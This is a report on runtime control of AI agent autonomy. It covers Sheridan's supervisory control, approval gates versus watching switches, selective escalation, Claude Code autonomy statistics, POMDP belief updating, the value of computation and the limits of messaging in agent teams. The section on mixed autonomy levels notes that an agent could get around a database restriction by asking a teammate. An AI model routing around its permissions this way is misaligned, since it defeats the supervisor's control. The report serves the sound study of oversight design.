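# Runtime Autonomy Control and Selective Human Oversight of Resource-Constrained Agent Teams

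## What runtime control of agent autonomy means

Runtime control of agent autonomy means deciding, while computer agents are working, which actions they may take alone and which need a person's consent. Engineers faced this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they began to let computers partly control undersea and space machinery. The problem has returned on a much larger scale with software agents built on language models, which edit code, send messages and run commands, sometimes for hours without a pause. One person may now supervise a whole team of them and have time to look at only a small part of what they do.

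### Agents, teams and supervisors

An agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into four parts: a goal, which may be incomplete or may change; a memory that persists between interactions; an interface to the environment, which determines what actions the agent can take and what observations it can receive; and a "policy generator", which works out what to do. This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes a robot that follows a fixed trajectory, as well as a program that repairs a computer cluster using rules an engineer wrote beforehand. Researchers who study robot teams usually define agents more broadly, including any machine that selects its actions based on what it senses, even if an engineer wrote its rules.

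An observation is any information that reaches an agent through its interface, such as a camera image, the contents of a file or a message from another agent. An agent team is several agents working on a joint task, each with its own observations, computation budget and actions, so two members can have quite different information at the same time. The supervisor is the person who can approve, correct or stop the team's actions while it runs. Software can fill a similar role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines a "user" as any human or AI that issues the initial request, so one agent can be the user of another. This report reserves "supervisor" for people, because a second program adds computation but not human attention.

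An agent's autonomy level is the set of actions it may take without a person's consent. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-bounded work. Autonomy also does not depend on how many tools an agent has, and they give the example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Similarly, Foster points out that an agent able to delete a database may not have the authority to do so in pursuit of every goal. A supervisor can therefore adjust an agent's autonomy without changing its abilities.

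### Why control at runtime

Runtime is the period when a system is in use and acting on the world. Runtime control applies to a particular action during this period, while a person or mechanism can still prevent or change it. Training happens earlier and changes an agent's general dispositions. Testing before deployment samples the agent's behaviour in situations the testers choose, and a later audit reconstructs what happened.

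Foster explains why testing cannot replace runtime control. The cluster-repair program has a fixed mapping from situations to responses, which engineers can inspect before switching the program on. An agent that composes its plans as it goes has no such mapping. Engineers can inspect only the component that generates the plans, and they may be unable to prove that every plan it might produce is safe. Foster therefore proposes enforcing the important limits outside the agent, in a small trusted mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent proposes. Testing can show that an agent errs in one action out of ten, which helps in setting its autonomy level, but it cannot identify in advance which actions will be wrong.

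Runtime control is easier to confuse with audit. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, separates auditing after the event from monitoring during the work, and both from "steering", in which users set an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report is exercising real-time oversight, and the correction helps that patient. A designer who notices over many cases that the system has drifted, and retrains it, is exercising systemic oversight, which helps only later patients.

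Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish real-time from periodic oversight by whether a person can intervene before an individual output takes effect, which is a better test than elapsed time. If a company holds its system's decisions overnight and releases them after a morning review, the oversight is still real-time, though delayed. If someone reads the logs each week and adjusts the system's settings, the oversight is periodic, because the logged decisions have already taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, examined periodic oversight. Permissions that a person sets in advance are less clear-cut. Baum and Laux count them as a form of control over the running system if they apply to a particular deployment and the person can inspect the results and revise the permissions. If nobody can revise the permissions,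 setting them is ordinary design.

### From Sheridan's supervisor to three arrangements of oversight

Much of the vocabulary for the person's role comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms at different degrees of automation. Distance was one of the original difficulties, because an operator who steers a remote arm by delayed pictures has to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes supervisory control as a way around the delay. The person sends goals and constraints, as if directing a human subordinate, and a computer at the remote site carries out the task with its own sensors. This also helped when there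 was no delay but the machine had to react faster than a distant operator could.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gave the supervisor six functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer through commands, monitoring the automatic execution, detecting when the computer has failed or finished, intervening in an emergency or to reprogram it, and learning from the experience. The report also describes a single station that coordinates many subordinate computers, with a link that switches between them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply these functions to present-day AI agents and identify monitoring as the weak one. People's attention drifts, they get used to anomalies, and the more a machine does by itself, the less they can follow without losing the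 benefit of automation. The supervisor's useful work therefore shifts towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

How much monitoring and intervening remains depends on the arrangement. In one, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. In another, the agent proceeds by default while a person watches and can stop it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, placed the two at adjacent levels of a numbered scale. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents a difference in kind as one more increment. They call the approver a gate and the watcher a switch. If the supervisor is away, all the work stops under a gate but continues under a switch.

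Each arrangement has a weakness. Approval takes the supervisor's time for every action, even trivial ones, and a supervisor who approves out of habit doesn't stop bad actions. Watching takes less time per action, but when a supervisor doesn't intervene, it is hard to tell whether they judged the action sound or never saw it. Baum and Laux argue that only the watcher's role counts as oversight, because an approver is part of the process being overseen. This seems partly a matter of definition, since an approver who reads each proposal carefully and rejects the bad ones prevents the same harm as an alert watcher. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that an approver may lack critical distance.

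The remaining option is selective oversight, in which a rule applied while the system runs picks the actions to escalate, or send to a human supervisor. The rule can be a simple list. At the "approver" level in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user specifies before work begins which events require approval, such as any login screen. The rule can also depend on circumstances, such as how uncertain the agent is. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Reviewing every item would leave her no benefit from delegating, but checking only monthly patterns would miss the confidential draft that went to a journalist. She therefore sets the conditions for escalation in advance and revises them after inspecting the results. Selective oversight thus puts a gate in front of some actions and lets the others run, with or without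 someone watching. Unlike under universal approval, a wrong action that the rule doesn't select may get no review at all.

In practice, people combine these arrangements and change how they do so as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when the default setting required approval of each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving actions to active monitoring, though the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes people caught. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context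 or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the approval prompts.

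### Autonomy by kind of action

It is usually better to decide how autonomous an agent should be for each of its functions than for the agent as a whole. Parasuraman and colleagues asked which functions of a system to automate, and how far to automate each. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could react. A person can control the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. In office work, the stakes matter more than the speed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that may reasonably move a routine appointment without asking but should not cancel an important meeting.

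How much autonomy an agent gets can also depend on whether its actions can be undone. Foster recommends that agents working under uncertainty prefer reversible actions and need stronger justification for irreversible ones. This may take little human attention, since Anthropic estimated from nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The estimate is rough because a model classified each call in isolation. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not reliably recognise which ones those are.

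Since an autonomy level is a set of permitted actions, two levels can differ without either being higher. For example, one agent may be allowed to publish documentation but not change the database, while a teammate may be allowed to do the reverse. Feng and colleagues expect a team with mixed levels to work better than a uniform one, because a team of agents that all wait for instructions would sit idle, while a team of fully independent agents might exchange few messages and be hard to steer or debug. In a mixed team, though, an agent without permission to change the database could get around that restriction by asking a teammate to do it. Foster proposes that an agent handing over a subtask should pass on only part of its own permissions and budget, and be able to take them back.

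### A maintenance team and its limits

The following example is invented, and its figures serve only to make later calculations concrete. Eight agents maintain a company's software under one supervisor.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents in the team | 8 |
| Actions each agent proposes per day | 100 |
| Actions the team proposes per day | 800 |
| Supervisor's working time per day | 480 minutes |
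| Time to review one action properly | 4 minutes |
| Actions the supervisor can review per day | 120 (15% of 800) |
| Share of actions that are wrong | 10% |
| Time to repair one wrong action | 16 minutes |

The 120 actions are the supervisor's review capacity, the number a person can examine properly in a given time. Foster describes human attention as a scarce resource that agents compete for. Detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds. More review time does not always help. Mirsky and colleagues note that escalation achieves little if the person lacks the context or expertise to judge what is escalated.

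Computation is the other scarce resource. Foster draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision-makers look for a course of action that is good enough because their limited information, time and computing power prevent them from finding the best one. Such an agent has to choose how much computation to use on a decision and whether to use some of the supervisor's attention, as well as what to decide. One resource can partly replace the other. An agent that reads more of the code before proposing a change may have less need to ask about it, and one that skips the reading to save computation may leave the supervisor to do the missing work in four minutes.

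## Why limited computation gives an agent only a partial view

Suppose one agent in the maintenance team wants to change a function that forty files use. There is a 20% chance that one of those files relies on the function's old behaviour and would break, and the agent has no reason to suspect any file more than another. It is allowed to open all forty but has only enough computation to read ten. If it reads ten and finds no conflict, it still doesn't know whether the change is safe. This is an example of partial observation, in which the information an agent has does not determine the state of its world.

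### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A state in this model describes everything that affects what happens next. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which applies the model to agents built on language models, lists eight components.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | The conflict is in file 1, in file 2 and so on, or there is none (41 states) |
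| A | Actions | Read a file, or submit the change |
| O | Observations | The file is clean, or it conflicts |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and action | Reading a file changes nothing |
| Z | Probability of each observation, given the state and action | A file looks clean unless it holds the conflict |
| R | Reward | Minus the cost of reading, minus the cost of any breakage |
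| γ | Weight of later rewards against earlier ones | 1, since the task is short |
| μ₀ | Starting probabilities | 0.5% for each file, 80% for no conflict |

The agent sees only observations, not the state itself, and its latest observation is rarely enough to act on. For example, finding no problem in a tenth file means little unless the agent remembers what it found in the other nine. In general, the agent needs its whole history of actions and observations, which grows at every step. A belief state is a compact replacement for that history that assigns each state s a probability, b(s) = Pr(s | b₀, h), where b₀ is the starting belief and h is the history. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that an agent that chooses by its belief state alone can do as well as one that consults the entire history.

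The agent updates its belief in two steps. It first predicts how its action a may have changed the world, and then corrects the prediction using the new observation o:

- Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all states s
- Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

The division makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, reading ten clean files rules out ten possibilities of 0.5% each. That leaves 15% for a conflict in the other thirty files and 80% for no conflict, so the probability of a conflict is 15/95, or 15.8%. After twenty clean files, half the total, it is 10/90, or 11.1%, which is still more than half the original 20%. The prediction step changes nothing here because reading doesn't alter the files. If a teammate were editing them in the meantime, the step would put some probability back on files the agent had already read.

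An agent can easily store forty-one probabilities, but if every file could hold a conflict independently of the others, there would be 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion. The agent would then have to simplify the belief itself. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) describes one method, which keeps a separate probability for each variable and multiplies them to get the probability of a whole state. This takes forty numbers instead of more than a trillion but discards the connections between variables. In the original example, where at most one file can conflict, it would put the risk after ten clean files at 14.0% instead of 15.8%.

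Planning is even harder. According to *Belief-State Engine*, finding the best plan exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, so nobody knows an efficient general method. When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable. The belief state is therefore best understood as what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the agent's observations, which a real agent may be unable to compute.

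### Missing sensors and unread files

An agent may have a partial view because it lacks a sensor, which for a software agent usually means a missing permission or connection. For example, if the change would break a program that a customer keeps on a private machine, the agent cannot discover this by reading the company's own files. An agent may also have a compute-limited view, where it could reach the information but lacks the resources to read, store or process it, as with the thirty unread files.

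The most practical way to distinguish an unread file from the customer's program is by what would remove the agent's ignorance. Four times the budget would let the agent read every file but not learn about the program, while access to the customer's machine would help with the program but leave the agent without the budget to read the files. The distinction is debatable. A POMDP treats the two cases identically, since the agent has received no observation about file 31 or about the customer's program. One could also argue that an agent with access to all forty files observes everything and has merely failed to use it.

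A harder case is an agent that reads all forty files but misses the conflict, perhaps because finding it requires tracing a value through several functions. A perfect reasoner with the same observations would be certain of the conflict, so the problem is the agent's reasoning, not its sensors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists a related difficulty, logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. A POMDP can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that the agent draws every conclusion that follows from its observations. The agent's view is still limited by computation, since more processing would reveal the conflict.

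Herbert Simon made a similar point about people in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He suggested that a decision-maker's state of information is as much a characteristic of the decision-maker as of the environment. Limits on computation can constrain a choice just as external obstacles do. Simon wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

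### A world larger than the agent

A bigger budget would deal with the thirty unread files. There is also an argument that some partial observation would remain whatever the budget, and it has three premises:

1. An agent's memory and processing are finite, so it has a finite number of internal configurations.
2. The world contains the agent, its inputs and much else that can vary, so it has more possible states than the agent has combinations of configuration and input.
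3. The agent's next action depends only on its configuration and its current input.

At least two different states of the world therefore leave the agent with the same configuration and input. The agent cannot distinguish these states, so it will behave the same way in both, even if they call for different actions. For instance, an agent with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 configurations, so it cannot have a separate one for each of the trillion possible arrangements of conflicts in forty files.

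The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which many standard theories of rational choice leave out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. An agent inside its environment can't, because a complete model of the environment would include the agent, and the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

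The big world hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn a fixed best solution and should keep adapting instead. Earlier researchers often imposed this limit by hand, for example by capping an agent's memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by deriving the limit from the agent's place inside its environment.

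The environment is an unbounded set of locations, each holding one of a finite set of symbols. It can carry out any algorithm, and the same local rule updates every location from a finite neighbourhood. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires knowing the cell and the 24 around it, and the number of cells needed keeps growing with the number of steps. A computationally embedded agent is a finite region of such an environment. One set of locations holds its inputs, another its outputs and a third, Θ, its internal state, and the environment's own rule carries out its computation.

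Let X be the locations that hold the agent's inputs, and let bᵏ(Θ) be the locations outside the agent's internal state whose contents help determine that state k steps later. Under Proposition 2, if bᵏ(Θ) = X for some k, the agent's environment is a POMDP, and the agent is a policy with a memory acting on it. The condition means that anything outside the agent can affect its internal state over those k steps only through its inputs. In the proof, the agent's observation is partial because it reads X and never the whole state.

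Real software often breaks this condition. For example, a teammate might edit an agent's notes file while the agent is running, which changes the agent's memory without going through its inputs. The proposition would then no longer guarantee that a POMDP describes the agent's situation, although the edit wouldn't give the agent a complete view.

By Proposition 3, an agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space. Because that space is finite, the agent must eventually return to a state it has been in before, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. For example, with an unchanging input, a machine with 1,000 internal states cannot produce a pattern that takes 1,001 steps to repeat. The environment does not have this limit because its state can grow without bound.

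Lewandowski and colleagues note two further limits on what an embedded agent can observe. The agent has a minimum size, so it cannot read arbitrarily fine detail. It may also run more slowly than its environment, because the environment can need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's computation. The maintenance agent has a similar speed problem whenever its teammates edit files faster than it can read them.

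### Whether the limit matters for a given task

As computers get cheaper, agents can do more computation, which may remove this problem for bounded tasks. An agent that can read all forty files in a task, instead of only ten, will find any conflict among them that it is able to recognise, however much information exists outside the task.

More computation helps less than one might expect over a wider range of tasks. If an agent stores a separate probability for every state, each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so doubling its memory lets it handle 41 uncertain files instead of 40. The approximations that avoid this growth discard information. If the agent's teammates also get more computation, the world can become harder to model, because the agent must also predict their behaviour.

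Lewandowski and colleagues define "interactivity" as, roughly, the extent to which an agent's past behaviour makes its complex future behaviour predictable. They prove that an agent's capacity always limits the interactivity it can achieve, and that this limit rises with capacity. In their experiments, wider and deeper linear networks sustained more interactivity, while the performance of nonlinear networks collapsed. These results are modest evidence about practical agents, because the networks had at most four layers and the agent observed only its own actions.

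A better objection is that an agent needs only the information relevant to its task. It doesn't have to tell two world states apart if the same action is right in both. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a "sufficient information state" as a summary that gives the same probabilities for the current state as the complete record would. An agent can choose optimally from such a summary, and an even smaller one may be enough for a particular task. The maintenance agent doesn't need to know what the forty files are for, only whether any of them relies on the old behaviour.

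Someone has to find out what is relevant. If the agent knew that only ten files could possibly conflict, reading those ten would give it everything it needed. But it usually has to do some reading to identify them, and that reading uses some of the same limited computation. So the objection is right that a complete view is unnecessary, but an agent may still lack the computation to get an adequate one.

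The propositions establish that some behaviour is beyond any given embedded agent, but not that the behaviour is useful or that the agent will make mistakes in checking files, writing code or anything else. A small program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, even in an infinite universe. The propositions also don't explain the ten-file budget, which comes from the price of computation and may be far below the agent's capacity. A team has to measure how often an agent errs on a particular kind of work.

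### The value of further computation

An agent usually can't look at everything, so it has to decide when to stop looking and act. It can settle for an option that is good enough, as Simon proposed in what became known as the theory of bounded rationality. He found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations that economic theory assumed, which required extensive knowledge, stable preferences and enough computational skill to find the best available choice.

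In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller can take the first that meets this price without knowing what later offers would be. In chess, a player looks for positions that are clearly won and then examines only the lines of play that might lead to them. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. The next eight moves by each player might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

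Simon's method has the advantage that the chooser doesn't have to estimate how much effort it would take to get more information. This is also its weakness, because a fixed standard of "good enough" doesn't account for that effort. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead treated each step of a search as a decision, just like an action in the world. A step has value if it is likely to lead to a better action, but it also takes computational effort.

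*Learning to select computations* (2017) builds on earlier work to define the value of a computation. Given the agent's current belief, this value is the expected improvement in its decision from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of that computation and any that follow. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent continues while some computation has positive value and otherwise takes the action that looks best. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice, such as reading a file that cannot conflict, has no value, even if the agent would learn a lot from it.

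*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) applied the rule to the board game Othello. A program that weighed the value of each step played eight games against a standard search program that looked six moves ahead. It won six of them while examining about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard program. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. Eight games is a small sample, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

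Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by valuing each step as though it were the last, though they showed that this assumption does not hold in general. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) explain that this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several pieces of evidence and no single one looks worth having. They prove that whenever the shortcut favours continuing, so does the best possible policy, and that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. This limits only the average, and in some problems a single run can be arbitrarily long, so a team may still want a hard cap.

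An agent whose computation is capped or may be interrupted needs a usable result even if it doesn't finish. Anytime algorithms return an answer whenever they stop, and the answer tends to improve with time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) recommends them for work such as real-time diagnosis and mobile robot control, where finding the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the expense. The file check is an anytime procedure because the agent can report the remaining risk after any number of files, unlike a compiler that gives no result until it finishes. The paper is mainly about systems that must divide the available time among several anytime components.

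### Whether to read another file

Suppose the team needs sixteen minutes to repair the wrong action that follows a missed conflict, while a maintenance agent that finds the conflict can adjust its change without losing any time. Reading one more file then saves, on average, sixteen minutes multiplied by the probability that the file holds the conflict. The resources used to read a file can also be measured in minutes, as the repair time the team would accept to avoid reading it.

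| Clean files so far | Chance that a conflict remains | Chance that the next file holds it | Value of reading the next file, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.50% | 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0.53% | 5.1 seconds |
| 20 | 11.1% | 0.56% | 5.3 seconds |
| 30 | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.6 seconds |
| 39 | 0.6% | 0.62% | 6.0 seconds |

Each clean file makes a conflict less likely but leaves fewer places where one could be, so reading the next file becomes more valuable. If the first file is worth reading, the agent should therefore read them all, unless it finds the conflict or runs out of budget.

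Suppose each file takes 3 seconds to read. The agent stops if it finds the conflict, so a full check covers 36.1 files on average and takes about 108 seconds. It saves an expected 192 seconds of repairs (20% of sixteen minutes), so the agent should do it. At 10 seconds per file, the check would take 361 seconds, and the agent should submit the change at once and accept the 20% risk. If the function handles payments and a mistake would take 160 minutes to repair, reading the first file alone saves an expected 48 seconds, and the agent should read everything even at 10 seconds per file.

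At 5 seconds per file, the shortcut of valuing one step at a time gives the wrong answer. Reading the first file would save only 4.8 seconds, so the agent would submit immediately, even though a full check would take about 181 seconds and save 192. The loss is small, but the example shows that a series of reads can be worthwhile when the first one alone is not. Under Simon's rule, an agent told to stop once the risk was below 5% would read 32 clean files, whether each took 3 seconds or 10.

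These calculations subtract a penalty for reading from the benefit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) formalises the same choice between exploring and committing for language-model agents, but it multiplies the reward for success by a discount that depends on the exploration so far. A query that takes 1% off the reward therefore reduces it by more on a valuable task than on a trivial one. Discounting suits work where delay makes the result less valuable, while subtraction suits work where each file read carries a fixed penalty.

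With a budget of ten files at 3 seconds each, the agent should use the whole budget. If all ten are clean, the remaining risk is 15.8%, with an expected repair time of two and a half minutes, and the agent has to submit the change anyway or ask someone. It would do much better if it knew where to look. Suppose a quick text search identifies ten files that together carry 80% of the risk. Reading the first of these is worth 15 seconds, and if all ten are clean, the remaining risk is 4.8%. Reading another file is then worth only 1.5 seconds, less than the 3 seconds it takes, so the agent should stop and submit even if its budget covers all forty. But if the search is wrong and those ten files are no more likely than the others to hold the conflict, the agent will act on an estimate of 4.8% when the evidence supports 15.8%.

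## How a partial view affects a team of agents

Four members of the maintenance team could cover all forty files by reading ten each, but each agent would know only its own ten, and a problem can depend on files that different agents read. For example, one agent might see that the billing code stores dates without a time zone, while another sees that the changed function treats every date as London time. Together, these facts mean that the company will charge some customers in Tokyo on the wrong day, but each is harmless alone, so neither agent has an obvious reason to report what it saw.

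### Several agents compared with one controller

The standard model of this situation is the decentralised POMDP, or DEC-POMDP, which extends the single-agent POMDP to a team. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, define it for m agents:

- The next state depends on everyone's actions: P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ).
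- Each agent receives its own observation, with probabilities O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′).
- The team receives a single reward, R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), so its members have no conflicting interests.
- Each agent has a local policy, which chooses its next action from its own history of observations. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent.

The planning problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

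If one controller received every observation and chose every action, the team's problem would be an ordinary POMDP, and the controller could combine all the observations into one belief state and act on that. A member of a team can form a belief from its own observations, but its best action also depends on what its teammates are about to do, which depends on observations it hasn't seen. An agent about to delete an old file, for example, has to consider whether a teammate has found a use for it and what the teammate would do in either case.

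Bernstein and colleagues proved that this planning problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which grows like 2 raised to some power of the problem's size. The solution may also be exponentially long. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. With three or more agents, the result holds even if the team's combined observations always determine the exact state.

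Planning for a single agent is easier. If the agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency. For a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm is impossible. Bernstein and colleagues did prove this for a DEC-POMDP, so no advance in programming or AI will produce an efficient algorithm that always finds the best joint policy. An exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

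The proof uses a puzzle in which neighbouring tiles on a huge square grid have to match. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position without communicating. The team loses a point if the positions are next to each other and the tiles don't match, or if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. A controller that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit together. Separate agents need an answer for every position, because neither knows what the other has seen. They can be sure of never losing a point only if their answers form a valid tiling of the whole grid.

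This is a worst-case result about finding the best plan. It leaves open how hard typical problems are and whether a good plan is much easier to find than the best one. If few of the forty files depend on each other, the maintenance agents can work almost separately and lose little. The result also doesn't predict how often a team will make mistakes. Teams built on language models improvise and message each other as they work, rather than computing optimal joint policies.

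### Limits on messages

A team could act like a single controller if every agent could share everything it observed immediately and without using any resources. But each message uses tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, for both the sender and the recipient. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) describes the resulting limits with four quantities.

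| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W | Context window | The most tokens an agent can read at once |
| m | Message length | Tokens in each message |
| γ(m) | Message fidelity | How much of the signal survives a message of length m (1 means all of it) |
| ρ | Shared-error correlation | How far agents are right and wrong on the same occasions (0 means independently) |

In a star, N agents report to one agent that makes the decision. The decision-maker must read all N reports at once, so if each report takes m tokens and it has room for W tokens of reports, then Nm ≤ W. With room for 8,000 tokens and reports of 1,000 tokens each, the star can hold eight reporting agents. Cutting the reports to 500 tokens makes room for sixteen, but each report then leaves out more.

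In a tree, agents report in groups of b to intermediate agents, which combine each group's reports into one message and pass it up. The limit applies to each group separately, so it becomes bm ≤ W. With groups of five and three layers, a tree can cover 125 agents while no agent reads more than 5,000 tokens at a time.

The disadvantage of a tree is that information passes through several summaries on the way up. Liu and colleagues prove that a controller able to read all the messages could do at least as well as one that reads only summaries, since it could write the summaries itself. A tree is therefore useful only because a controller can read a limited amount.

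A finding can become less reliable as it passes along a chain of agents. Suppose an agent's yes-or-no finding is right 90% of the time, and each handoff accidentally reverses one finding in twenty. After three handoffs, the finding is right only 79% of the time. Handoffs can still be worthwhile if each agent adds new evidence, for example by running a test.

### Amplifying or losing a weak signal

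A tree of agents can sometimes make up for lost information by combining many answers. In the main version of the model, the agents at the bottom answer the same yes-or-no question, and each agent above them takes a majority vote of the reports it receives. Liu and colleagues measure quality by the bias μ, the edge over guessing. Accuracy is (1 + μ)/2, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2.

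Sending the votes up one layer multiplies their bias by γ. If γ is 0.6, for example, one vote in five arrives reversed. The majority vote then increases the bias, because independent errors partly cancel out. With five voters, it multiplies a small bias by 1.875. Shared errors do not cancel, and the model represents them by assuming that, with probability ρ, all five voters cast the same vote. For groups of five, the overall gain per layer on a weak signal is:

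α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.875)

If α is greater than 1, a weak signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off. Otherwise, the signal shrinks and the team's answer gets closer to a guess. When γ is 0.6, α falls from 1.125 with independent errors to 0.915 with a shared-error correlation of 0.4, crossing 1 at a correlation of about 0.24.

Applying these equations to a three-layer tree of 125 agents, each right 60% of the time, gives the following accuracy for the final answer.

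| | Every vote arrives intact | One vote in five arrives reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 95.2% | 63.7% |
| Shared errors (ρ = 0.4) | 80.3% | 57.5% |

With correlated errors and message loss, 125 agents are less accurate together than any one of them alone. Adding layers would lower accuracy further, towards 50%. If the errors were independent and message loss stayed the same, extra layers would raise accuracy to at most about 85%.

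Liu and colleagues' predictions closely matched 50,000 simulated runs of trees with ten and thirty layers. The simulated agents behaved exactly as the model requires, so this checks the mathematics but not the assumptions. A real ten-layer tree with groups of five would need almost ten million agents. Real messages can also include reasons that the recipient can check, and the correlation may change from task to task. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which changes would help than for predicting a team's accuracy.

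Even a team that does better than each of its members may be a poor use of the budget, because one agent could have used the whole budget to think for longer. In the model, doubling one agent's computation multiplies its bias by 2^β, while doubling the number of agents multiplies the team's bias by 2^s, where s = log α / log b. The team can beat one agent on the same budget if s > β, the signal is still weak, and the budget is large enough to cover the agents' messages.

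In the example with reversed votes and independent errors, s is only 0.07, so doubling the number of agents increases the bias by about 5%. If doubling one agent's computation increases its bias by more than that, the single agent is the better choice. With intact votes, s is 0.39, and doubling the number of agents increases the bias by 31%. Liu and colleagues prove that s cannot exceed 0.5 under majority voting, so a team must at least quadruple in size to double its edge over guessing.

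### Teams and single agents on the same budget

The largest direct comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks. They gave every configuration of a task the same prompts, tools and overall computation budget, and compared five architectures:

- **Single:** one agent does all the work.
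- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate with each other.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the work, but agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The results varied enormously with the task. In the table, the changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

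| Benchmark | Work | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
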